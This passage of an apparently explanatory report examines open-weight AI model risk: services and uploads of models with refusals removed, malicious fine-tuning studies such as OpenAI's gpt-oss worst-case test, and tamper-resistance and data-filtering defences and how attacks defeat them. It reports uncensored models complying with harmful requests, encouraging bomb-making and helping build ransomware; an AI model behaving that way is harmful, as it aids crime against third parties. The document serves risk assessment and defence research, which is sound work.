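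Renting an uncensored model is a newer option. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among 529 on a major marketplace for hosted models. In September 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reported on a company selling subscriptions to models with their refusals removed. The company is a startup in Palo Alto, California, and its latest model is a version of GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*. Criminals also resell access. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that they increasingly run malicious services on top of uncensored models, so a customer may never learn which model a service uses.

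A subscriber needs neither skill nor hardware, but gives up some privacy, because the company running the model can see requests, keep payment records and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. That might deter someone planning a serious crime, who could instead download a smaller model and use it unobserved. It would matter less to someone who is merely curious or does not expect anyone to investigate. The deterrent effect depends largely on whether the company actually checks. Hadley wants hosting companies to look into customers who run uncensored models at scale, and warns that a service based in a permissive country could offer anyone with an account a very capable model with no refusals.

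### The dispute over hosting

People can get uncensored models from ordinary public websites, as NPR noted in a later version of its story about a demonstration of such models to US lawmakers in April 2026. One of the lawmakers, Andy Ogles, had said after the demonstration that such material was readily available on "kind of the black market".

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will do these things if asked, but whoever modified it may not have designed it for them. The company therefore has to judge that person's purpose, often with little evidence except the model's name and description.

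Hugging Face has been inconsistent about which of these models it removes. In early October 2026, Stokel-Walker reports, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. But the same account still offered another uncensored version to users who accepted certain conditions, and other accounts still offered models that they openly marketed for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model but not the others. It has been similarly inconsistent with tools for making fake sexual images, according to Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*.

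Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, called the site "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between doing that and distributing the results to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called uncensored copies "certainly problematic" because they give people, whatever their intent, abilities close to those of the best models.

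Weidmann replies that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine", and that criminals use AI models because the models are tools, like search engines. Weidmann also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. Arditi, whose research underlies the removal method now most common on Hugging Face, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

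Woodward and Weidmann could both be right about the facts. Most people who download an answering machine may be harmless, and a public library of such machines may still save the rest a lot of work. They disagree about whether the benefit to harmless users justifies the help to the others.

Stricter hosting rules would probably make some difference, because a small number of accounts supply most of the downloads. The effect would be smallest for small models, which people can now change for themselves in minutes, and greater for large ones, which fewer people have the equipment to change. The effect might not last. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his program accessible even if sites such as Hugging Face take uncensored copies down.

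### What removal leaves unchanged

Removing refusals adds no knowledge. A model that lacks the ability to write working malware will still lack it afterwards, although it will now try. Giving it a new ability takes further training.

Compliance rates can be misleading. Sokhansanj found that small models complied about as often as large ones, but their answers may not be as good. Answers score higher on the harmfulness measure Hossain and colleagues used if they are specific and convincing, and a wrong answer can be both. Hadley, who measures how much a model adds to what a person could find by searching, argues that "confident nonsense" adds nothing. But a beginner may not recognize bad instructions, and someone who follows them will probably fail and may hurt themselves or others in the process.

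A weak model can still be useful for part of a larger job. Sokhansanj describes a research team that used an uncensored model to produce a basic version of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay. The team then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards.

Removal may also affect people's intentions, which are mostly fixed in the rule for who acts. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at a counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that he worried less about harmful information than about encouragement. In demonstrations, some uncensored models responded cheerfully to the idea of building a bomb, and Hunter fears the effect on someone with no other social connections. Hadley likewise argues that small nudges add up over a long conversation. If this plausible concern is right, an uncensored model could raise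 g as well as lower c. But the evidence is what models wrote in demonstrations, and nobody has measured how often such replies lead a person to act.

Removing a model's refusals doesn't reduce the hardware needed to run it either. The largest open-weight models need roughly a hundred times the memory of an ordinary laptop. Hadley calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because it disappears as soon as someone with enough computing power offers the model as a service. For now, most people still can't run the most capable open-weight models privately.

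### Who uses uncensored copies

Some people want a model without refusals for good reasons. Schwartz mentions cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and Hunter says the police might use one to simulate possible terrorist attacks. Security teams also run into refusals during emergencies, as Hugging Face's staff did when they investigated the break-in at their company. But according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they then used Z.ai's own version of GLM-5.2, not an uncensored copy. Their experience is therefore a good argument for making open-weight models available, but a weaker one for uncensored copies.

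The evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. NPR reports that a person in a chat room for supporters of the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted help with scam calls got a recommendation for a program that removes refusals. Several people on X said they had made pornography with uncensored models, which may or may not have harmed anyone. These cases show that some users have bad intentions, but not how many.

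Hugging Face's download counts don't show how many people use a model. A person who runs a model on a fresh rented machine each day may download it every day, while a company that downloads it once and rents it to thousands of customers adds one to the count. Nearly a tenth of the collections that Sokhansanj found had no download figure. One ordinary 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba had 38.4 million downloads, almost as many as all the collections together.

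Even an exact count of users would leave their intentions unknown. The same 43.1 million downloads could lead to about 43 attempts at serious harm if one in a million led to an attempt, or about 43,000 if one in a thousand did.

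## Training a model for a harmful task: what greater effort adds

Making a model better at a harmful task takes more effort than removing its refusals. It requires examples of the task done well, someone who can tell good examples from bad ones, and usually much more computing power. Malicious fine-tuning can include both removing refusals and adding ability, but a lack of skill or effort would probably stop far more people from adding ability.

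A model that refuses a test question scores nothing on it, even if it could have answered correctly, so a low score can easily be mistaken for a lack of ability. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, measured how much ability refusals were hiding in Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which ranged from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. With their safeguards removed, the models showed substantially more dangerous ability in biology, chemistry and hacking, and the increase was greater in larger models, plausibly because they have more knowledge for refusals to hide.

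### An early experiment with court records

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Consideration of AI Openness*, tried to train ordinary open-weight models to give advice on crime. They wrote 200 questions and answers based on published Korean court judgments, which often describe in detail how an offender operated, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on them. For comparison, they used a general set of about 29,000 questions and answers on subjects such as racism and gambling, many of them unethical. Lawyers scored the resulting models' answers to 16 questions on a scale of 1 to 5.

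The original model mostly refused, and scored 1.1 for informativeness. Training on the general set made it willing to answer, but its score stayed at 1.1. Training on the 200 legal examples raised the score to 2.0, though the answers became much less fluent. Training on both sets raised it to 3.2. For this small model, willingness alone did almost nothing to make the answers more informative. The legal examples may have taught it facts from the judgments, or only to give more specific answers.

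The results were different when the researchers repeated the work with 600 fraud cases and a larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. GPT-4 scored the original model's answers at 1.56, those of the version trained only on the general set at 3.90, and those of the version trained on both sets at 4.84. The general set, which contained no fraud cases, therefore produced about 70% of the gain, presumably because the original model already contained a good deal of information about fraud. GPT-4's scores were also generous. A lawyer using the same scale gave the final model 2.90, where a 3 meant information that anyone could find with a simple internet search.

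The experiment therefore added some ability as well as willingness, but by the lawyer's marking it added no more than a search engine would. The effort was also very small, using 30 hours of processor time.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI made a far more expensive attempt in 2025. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a text-only model with 117 billion parameters, the company wanted to know how dangerous someone else could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) pointed out that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, although a determined attacker would modify that version first.

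Wallace and colleagues imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This adversary could not have built a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss much further. The researchers then acted as this adversary, using OpenAI's best internal methods. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards the better attempts.

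OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none. It then trained one version for biology and another for hacking. The biology version learned to search the web as it worked and practised on specialist questions, including some about errors in laboratory procedures, the model's weakest area. The hacking version practised on 264 challenges of the kind used in security competitions, in which players exploit a flaw to find hidden text. OpenAI did not release either version.

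For comparison, they tested three open-weight models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. They used specially worded requests to get round these models' refusals, rather than fine-tuning the models. The closed model was OpenAI's own o3. In the biology tests they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what an adversary might get by tricking a closed model.

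### What the training achieved

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* presents most of its biology scores as charts, but the website Paper Notes lists them as percentages in a summary. The expert scores come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Each middle column adds one step to the column before it.

| Biology test | gpt-oss as trained | Refusals removed | Web browsing added | Biology training added | o3 | Experts |
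|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners' unwritten knowledge (multiple choice) | 68.0 | 67.0 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 80 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | 0.0 | 62.5 | 66.9 | 71.5 | 72.0 | about 20 |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 26.5 | 22.5 | 25.6 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 54 |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 23.0 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 36.4 |

These figures are approximate. On the first test, o3 is about a point ahead in the summary but a point behind in the paper's text. The overall pattern still agrees with the paper, which attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and to browsing. On the long written answers, removing refusals accounts for 62.5 of the 71.5 points. The specialist training, which took the most expertise, added between 0.3 and 4.6 points.

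Without browsing, the best of the three other open-weight models scored 74.6, 76.8, 23.8 and 18.4 on the same four tests. Those scores were higher than gpt-oss's, also without browsing, on the first two tests, about the same on the third and lower on the fourth.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, in which the modified gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above a version of DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The paper's abstract, however, says that gpt-oss underperformed o3. OpenAI reports that SecureBio also did a wider assessment, which included attempts by people to misuse the model, and found it less reliable than o3 and its answers less deep.

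Training for hacking achieved even less. On professional-level challenges, the modified model scored three percentage points below o3, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was small enough that it could be due to chance. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own machine could tolerate that many failures, but on a live system the failures would probably attract attention.

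One reason for the poor result is that the original gpt-oss had never refused in these tests, so refusals weren't hiding any ability. Browsing helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from weaknesses that had little to do with security, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. If this is typical, a model's danger in hacking depends mainly on how capable its developer makes it for all users, and an attacker's extra training adds little.

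### From the scores to a release

Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below this level. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking even after malicious fine-tuning.

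OpenAI also decided that the release would not noticeably advance what open-weight models could do in biology, because another open-weight model already scored about as well on most tests. It published the weights on 5 August 2025, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to publish. In the abstract of the version for a 2026 machine-learning conference, also called *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they conclude that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

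That conclusion depends on the attack having been strong enough, on o3 being a sensible yardstick and on OpenAI's judgement of its own product.

### Was the adversary strong enough?

The imagined adversary was in some ways stronger than almost any real one, because few criminals have access to OpenAI's training software or the people who wrote it. Wallace and colleagues also tried several other ways to get better performance from the hacking model, but none raised its score by more than four percentage points.

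But the researchers list ways they might have fallen short. Their training data was fairly small and included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They gave the model simple tools, although other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several copies of a model. They also did not put back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, though those documents might have taught the model more than practice did.

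OpenAI's threat model also left out anyone much richer than the attacker it assumed. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. The company would mean no harm, but anyone could download the result.

A budget of several million dollars may also buy more than the study assumed. OpenAI says that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $4.2 million. An adversary with a budget near the top of the seven-figure range could therefore afford as much computing as the original training took, and would mainly lack expertise and data.

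The study estimated what a very capable team could do with limited data and the methods of mid-2025. People who download the weights can keep trying for years with whatever methods come later, so "worst case" is too strong a term for this estimate.

### Does falling below o3 still mean anything?

OpenAI used o3 in two ways, and the arrival of stronger models affects them differently. One was as a stand-in for the danger threshold. If o3 could not give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, a model no better at the relevant tasks probably cannot either. That reasoning holds even though stronger models now exist, so the finding is still informative about gpt-oss.

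The conclusion that gpt-oss was below High depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly, and o3's margin was thin. According to METR, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except the one about finding errors in published procedures. Much of the case therefore depended on this kind of troubleshooting. One outside reviewer recommended dropping that test from the threshold because it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests missed. None of the tests measured whether a novice with the model could do the laboratory work, which would require trials with people.

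The second use of o3 in OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* was as an example of what closed models could already do. It is now badly out of date for that purpose. It was not OpenAI's most capable model even then, since the company was already treating ChatGPT Agent, from July 2025, as High in biology. OpenAI has since released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, which are linked on its web page for the study. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro are also far more capable than o3.

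Better open-weight models are now available to anyone who wants to misuse one, which makes the release of gpt-oss look less important. But the developer of a leading open-weight model in late 2026 can no longer expect it to test below o3. The developer has to show that the model is below the danger threshold itself, which is harder without a safe model to compare it with. Wallace and colleagues expected this problem. They wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because the small increases in risk from a series of releases could add up to a large one.

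### Can a developer judge its own release?

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, who also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, accept in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI's process may seem sensible, but they call it "a moving target, tied to internal frameworks and made without external oversight". They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and presented no comparable tests. People outside the companies could only take their word that the releases were safe.

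The first complaint is fair, and the paper partly acknowledges it in its warning about a series of small steps. The complaint about oversight needs qualifying, because outsiders did examine the work. METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang saw an early draft and unpublished details of the training, and questioned the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. For instance, it added training on errors in procedures and created the test based on unpublished procedures.

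But METR reviewed the method and did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI limited the reviewers to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

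METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI answered that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had recorded them. Without these, nobody outside the company can check by how much gpt-oss passed, or whether a different result would have stopped the release.

A developer is well placed to run the attack because it knows the model and has the best tools for training it. But it also wants to release the model, which makes it a poor sole judge of what result would be too dangerous. Publishing the threshold before the test and letting outsiders check the result against it would solve much of this problem, without giving anyone the modified weights.

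### A test of potential harm

Malicious fine-tuning, used as a test, measures a model's potential harm. The testers assume the intent and supply the skill and effort themselves. The result therefore gives some information about the chance of success, p, for a person who has the intent and puts in the same skill and effort, but very little about how many such people there are.

The cost of training alone would rule out most actors. In the invented example, even the determined actors valued success at only $1 million, so spending $1 million on training would not be worthwhile even if success were guaranteed. Those who might pay are governments, rich criminal groups and companies with a lawful use for the result. But if one of them shares the trained model, others can use it without paying for the training. A high score is therefore a reason to ask who would do the training and whether they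 would share the model.

A low score is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model. If a serious attempt fails to make the model dangerous, the developer does not have to guess how many people would try. But the result applies only to the harms tested. The gpt-oss study looked at biology and hacking. It did not measure harassment or everyday fraud, where removing a model's refusals is enough to let it do damage. Petropoulos and colleagues report that hundreds of uncensored versions of gpt-oss appeared after its release, but the gpt-oss study does not show how people used them.

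The same distinction can matter in law. Kim and colleagues write that a person who markets a model that teaches criminal methods could be an accessory under Korean law, but, on the majority view, only if a user then commits the crime.

### What the 2026 framework asks for

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the developer Z.ai published recommendations for the most capable open-weight models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that developers should treat testing under malicious fine-tuning as a necessary step before release. It recommends that they judge a model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it, and assume that others will also edit, compress or combine the weights. It also says that auditors should have full access to the weights, and that developers should compare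 the model with existing tools and test it again after any major change.

The framework covers four kinds of user: ordinary people who use ready-made tools, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with resources like those of an AI company. It describes the threat better than a single imagined adversary would, because it allows for one group passing a modified model to another.

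The developer then places the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or limit access to approved users. In the red zone, the developer should suspend the release. Models that exceed the best closed ones need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while models well behind them need less.

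The boundaries between the zones are less definite than the colours suggest, because developers have to reach a "holistic judgment" about the model's abilities, its likely users, the setting in which they use it and society's capacity to cope. OpenAI used similar terms when it described its own decisions to METR. A company could follow the framework and still leave outsiders unable to tell what result would have led it to keep the weights private. Compliance is voluntary, and one of the framework's two sponsors releases the kind of model it covers.

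The framework uses Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which came out before it, as an example of a staged release. Z.ai first let chosen security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues do not say whether those evaluations included malicious fine-tuning, which matters for Anthropic's warning about modified versions of GLM-5.3. Moonshot reduced the hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which may make that model less useful to an attacker, but only trying to train the ability back in would show how much effort that takes.

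## Making modification harder

A developer cannot stop people from changing a model after publishing its weights, but it may be able to make harmful changes harder. In a survey of open technical problems, published in final form in March 2026, Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. They think a practical defence can at most make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Such a defence would raise c, the cost of getting a useful modified model, in the rule for who acts.

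Researchers have tried two main ways to make harmful modification harder. One is to train the model so that later harmful fine-tuning fails or ruins the model. The other is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model never learns it.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training takes no account of what happens if someone else later continues the training. In tamper-resistant training, the developer prepares for that, often by playing the attacker. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful examples, checks how the copy behaves, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, a survey of fifteen defences, write the quantity that the developer tries to make small as

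L(θ) + λ × R(θ′)

θ is the set of weights the developer will release, and θ′ is the set after the simulated attack. L is low when the released model is safe and useful. The penalty R is high when the attacked copy does what the attacker wants, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

In most of these defences, the penalty is high if the attacked copy complies with harmful requests. In a "self-destruction" defence, it is high if the attacked copy still works well on ordinary tasks, so the attacker ends up with a model that complies but is useless. Some defences do not simulate an attack. For example, the developer can train the model to keep refusing when its weights shift slightly in any direction, or scramble the internal activity that harmful text produces, so that fine-tuning has less to build on.

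Simulating attacks takes a lot of computing power. Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published the best-known method, TAR, in August 2024. It runs a new simulated attack for every update to the original model, so the developer has to keep each attack short. A real attacker can take thousands of steps, each a small adjustment to the weights after the model processes a batch of examples.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes a cheaper method called PATCHER. The developer runs one long simulated attack, records the total change it makes to the weights, δ, and reuses that change for many updates before running another attack. The quantity to make small is

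α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L now measures how far the model is from giving safe responses. The first term trains the model to stay safe after the attack's change, the second keeps it safe as released, and α sets the balance between them.

PATCHER's results depend heavily on which collection of harmful examples the attacker uses for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on one collection, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with PATCHER gave harmful answers to 18% of requests in one test, compared with 56% for the same model with ordinary safety training. With a different collection, the figures were 71% and 76%. The reductions of 53% to 68% reported in the paper's abstract all come from the first collection. An attacker can try several collections and keep the best result.

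### How the defences have held up

In December 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues published new tests of early claims of tamper resistance, covering TAR and an older defence. According to Zloczower and colleagues, Qi's team overturned conclusions from the original evaluations by changing details such as the random seed, the fine-tuning data or the prompt format.

TAR has not done much better since. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including the version of TAR that its inventors had released. Its worst harmfulness score after tampering was 0.12 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than that of the same Llama model without the defence. But TAR had cut the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from about 45% to 18% before any tampering. About eight points of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

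They also built seven defences and applied each to three models. None both withstood full-strength attacks and kept the model useful. The researchers also tried two defences, Booster and a version of TAR, against a weaker attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. After they tuned Booster against this attack, it cut the harmfulness of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company avoid accidentally weakening a model's refusals when fine-tuning it on the company's own records, but it is much less useful against someone who means to remove the refusals.

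Zloczower and colleagues tested whether defences still work when an attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six defences to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for 3,375 steps, at three different learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a 0-to-1 scale. For one Llama model at the highest learning rate, the six defended versions had final harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended version.

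One defence kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on the Zephyr model, but the defended model initially scored 0.43 on general ability, compared with 0.66 for the undefended one. The researchers ran each attack only once per setting and can't rule out that a still longer attack would have broken this defence too. They conclude that most current defences delay harmful fine-tuning rather than prevent it.

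The attacker has the advantage of acting second, because the developer must commit to a defence before release and the attacker can then study the weights and decide how long to train.

### Measuring tamper resistance

A claim that a model resists tampering means little unless it specifies the attacker's resources. Casper and colleagues note that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples, while outside testers have found that the best defences applied after the original training withstand only several hundred steps. The number of steps is also a poor measure of effort, because thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and someone who can run a hundred can usually run many more. Real attackers are limited more by money, specialist data and expertise.

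Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting harmfulness throughout the attack for both the defended model and an undefended one. A single measurement can make a defence look effective even if it would have failed had the attack continued a little longer.

The range of changes tested also matters, because an attacker needs only one that works. Hossain and colleagues tried nine methods and reported both the worst result, which shows how much damage is possible, and the average, which gives some idea of how long an attacker would have to search. Even that range is incomplete. Casper and colleagues point out that compressing a model or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards, and that researchers have not yet tested these changes on models trained to resist tampering.

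Evaluators need to test a model's usefulness both before and after an attack. The first test shows how much the defence degrades the model for ordinary users, and the second shows whether the attacker ends up with a useful model. Hossain and colleagues' limit of a 10% loss is sensible for the second test, but a fraudster who wants only convincing emails might not mind a model that can no longer answer chemistry questions.

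These requirements fit together in one quantity:

H(B) = the highest harmfulness that any modification costing at most B can reach while the model stays useful

A good defence keeps H(B) low even when B is large, without making the model worse for legitimate users. Testing can only give a lower bound on H(B), because someone may later find a better attack. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to report greater uncertainty about the remaining risk for open-weight models than for closed ones.

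Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had published the results of malicious fine-tuning before release.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A model that refuses to share dangerous knowledge still has it, but an attacker has to supply any knowledge the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without certain kinds of biology. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

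They filtered the data in two stages. First, a program searched for terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. About 92% of the main training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small AI model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then judged whether each remaining document was really about the unwanted subjects. This second stage used less than 1% as much computation as training the main model. The strictest filter skipped the second stage and removed every document flagged in the first, including many harmless ones.

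Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers tested the models on a public set of biology questions, which cover fairly harmless knowledge that stands in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a harder version that doesn't show the model the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but they warn that removing so much text could have effects that such tests don't detect.

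They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a trained model's internal response to harmful material.

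The attack was large for this research, but it used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training and took about 17 hours on two processors. At an assumed price of $3 an hour for each processor, it would cost roughly $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more steps would cost very little, but they think the real obstacle is finding good training material. The test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material may be harder to get. Nobody has worked out how much of it an attacker would need.

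### What filtering does not prevent

A model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely stopped this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

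This limits filtering less than it might seem to, because a person who has already found the right paper could read it without a model. A model that searches for the papers itself is a harder case. Human experts search their own field better than beginners do, so a model that lacks the background may also search badly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models when they wrote their survey.

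Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic and otherwise harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific facts to explain a laboratory method, and few documents contain those facts, but a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. Filtering is therefore a poor way to keep a model from writing threats or scam emails.

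Filtering is less clearly suited to hacking, because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Casper and colleagues list this among the open questions, along with whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filters. Amazon's Ergo has about 160 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Casper and colleagues cite gpt-oss, another large model, as a case where filtering was ineffective, but say that developers publish too little about their filters to explain why results differ. A developer may also not discover that a filter has failed until after a long and expensive training run, and then have to start again.

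### A challenge to *Deep Ignorance*

In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (October 2026) questioned whether the missing knowledge had made the filtered models resistant. What a model knows does not determine how fast it learns. Two models that give identical answers before fine-tuning can respond very differently to the same training, because the same calculation can be stored in weights that further training changes quickly or slowly.

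The researchers modified copies of the strictly filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart. The change took little compute and left each model's answers the same, but altered how it learned. They then trained the two originals and the two modified copies for 293 steps and tested all four on biology questions.

| Version | Questions used in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
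| Filtered, changed to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, changed to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

After modification, the filtered model matched the unfiltered one on the questions used in training. On new questions, the modified unfiltered model did slightly worse than the original filtered model, even though no biology had been removed from the unfiltered model's training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no tamper resistance against an attacker who can make such modifications.

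The results do not fully support that conclusion. A gap of six points remained on new questions, which are the better test of real knowledge, although the gap could be partly chance because each version had only three runs. The experiment was also less than a thirtieth as long as the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance*, so it does not show that the filtered model would have lost its advantage under that attack. Some of the improvement could also have come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions rather than learning biology.

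However, Rosati and colleagues make a convincing narrower point, that developers can't promise a model will be slow to retrain just because they have removed the dangerous knowledge. The researchers prove, using a very simple model built for the purpose, that a model can contain no information about a task and still learn it in a single step. They accept that filtering can still be useful, but a guarantee would have to cover what happens during an attack as well as the information the model contains at release.

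### Who a higher cost stops

In the invented example, modifying the open model alone costs $300, and the release adds 50 successes because the motivated actors switch to it from the closed model. If a defence raises this cost above $700, the closed model becomes the better choice for them, and the total falls from 202.5 successes to 152.5, the same as without the release. The idle actors were not going to modify the model in any case.

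Determined actors are much harder to deter. If the open model would raise their chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, it is worth an extra $100,000 to them, and using it also saves the $5,000 they would otherwise spend working without AI. A defence therefore has to raise the cost of using the model above $105,000 before they give up on it. None of the defences that researchers broke with a few thousand steps of fine-tuning adds nearly that much.

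All this assumes that each person does the work alone. If one skilled actor defeats the defence and shares the result, the ready-made copy still costs its users $10, and the total rises to 4,202.5 however long the work took. The defence then fails against both idle and motivated users, even though neither group could have broken it itself.

### Scarce knowledge and useful delays

The chance that someone shares a restored model depends on what they have to restore. Many hobbyists can get a model to stop refusing, because examples of compliance are easy to write. Restoring specialised virology knowledge takes suitable documents and someone who can tell whether the model has learned them correctly. Few people have both, and those people need the model's help least. If assembling the material does cost tens of thousands of dollars or more, the cost added by filtering could approach the $105,000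 that would deter even the determined actors in the example.

A single public copy would still end that protection, and it might come from a well-meaning company like the biotechnology start-up in METR's example. Filtering is most promising for knowledge that is rare, hard to check and of little use to legitimate businesses.

A defence that eventually fails can still be worth having if it fails late enough. In Commey's model, adversaries who cannot use a release find substitutes at the rate λ. If a defence holds completely until time d and then collapses, it removes a share of what the release would have added over time equal to

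1 − e^(−λd)

At Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, a defence that lasts a year removes about 61% of what they would have gained from the release, and one that lasts a week removes about 2%. Opportunists have fewer substitutes, so the same delay removes a smaller share of their gain, but it still prevents the harm they would have done in the meantime.

The value of the delay also depends on how people use it. A few months could be enough to repair software that the model is good at attacking, or to get more laboratories to screen orders for dangerous DNA. The delay is worth very little if people can already download an equally capable model without the defence.

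## Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

A new release may change very little if people can already download an equally capable model, even if they go on to do a lot of harm with the new one. Marginal risk takes account of this by comparing two expected harms:

M = (expected harm with the release) − (expected harm without it)

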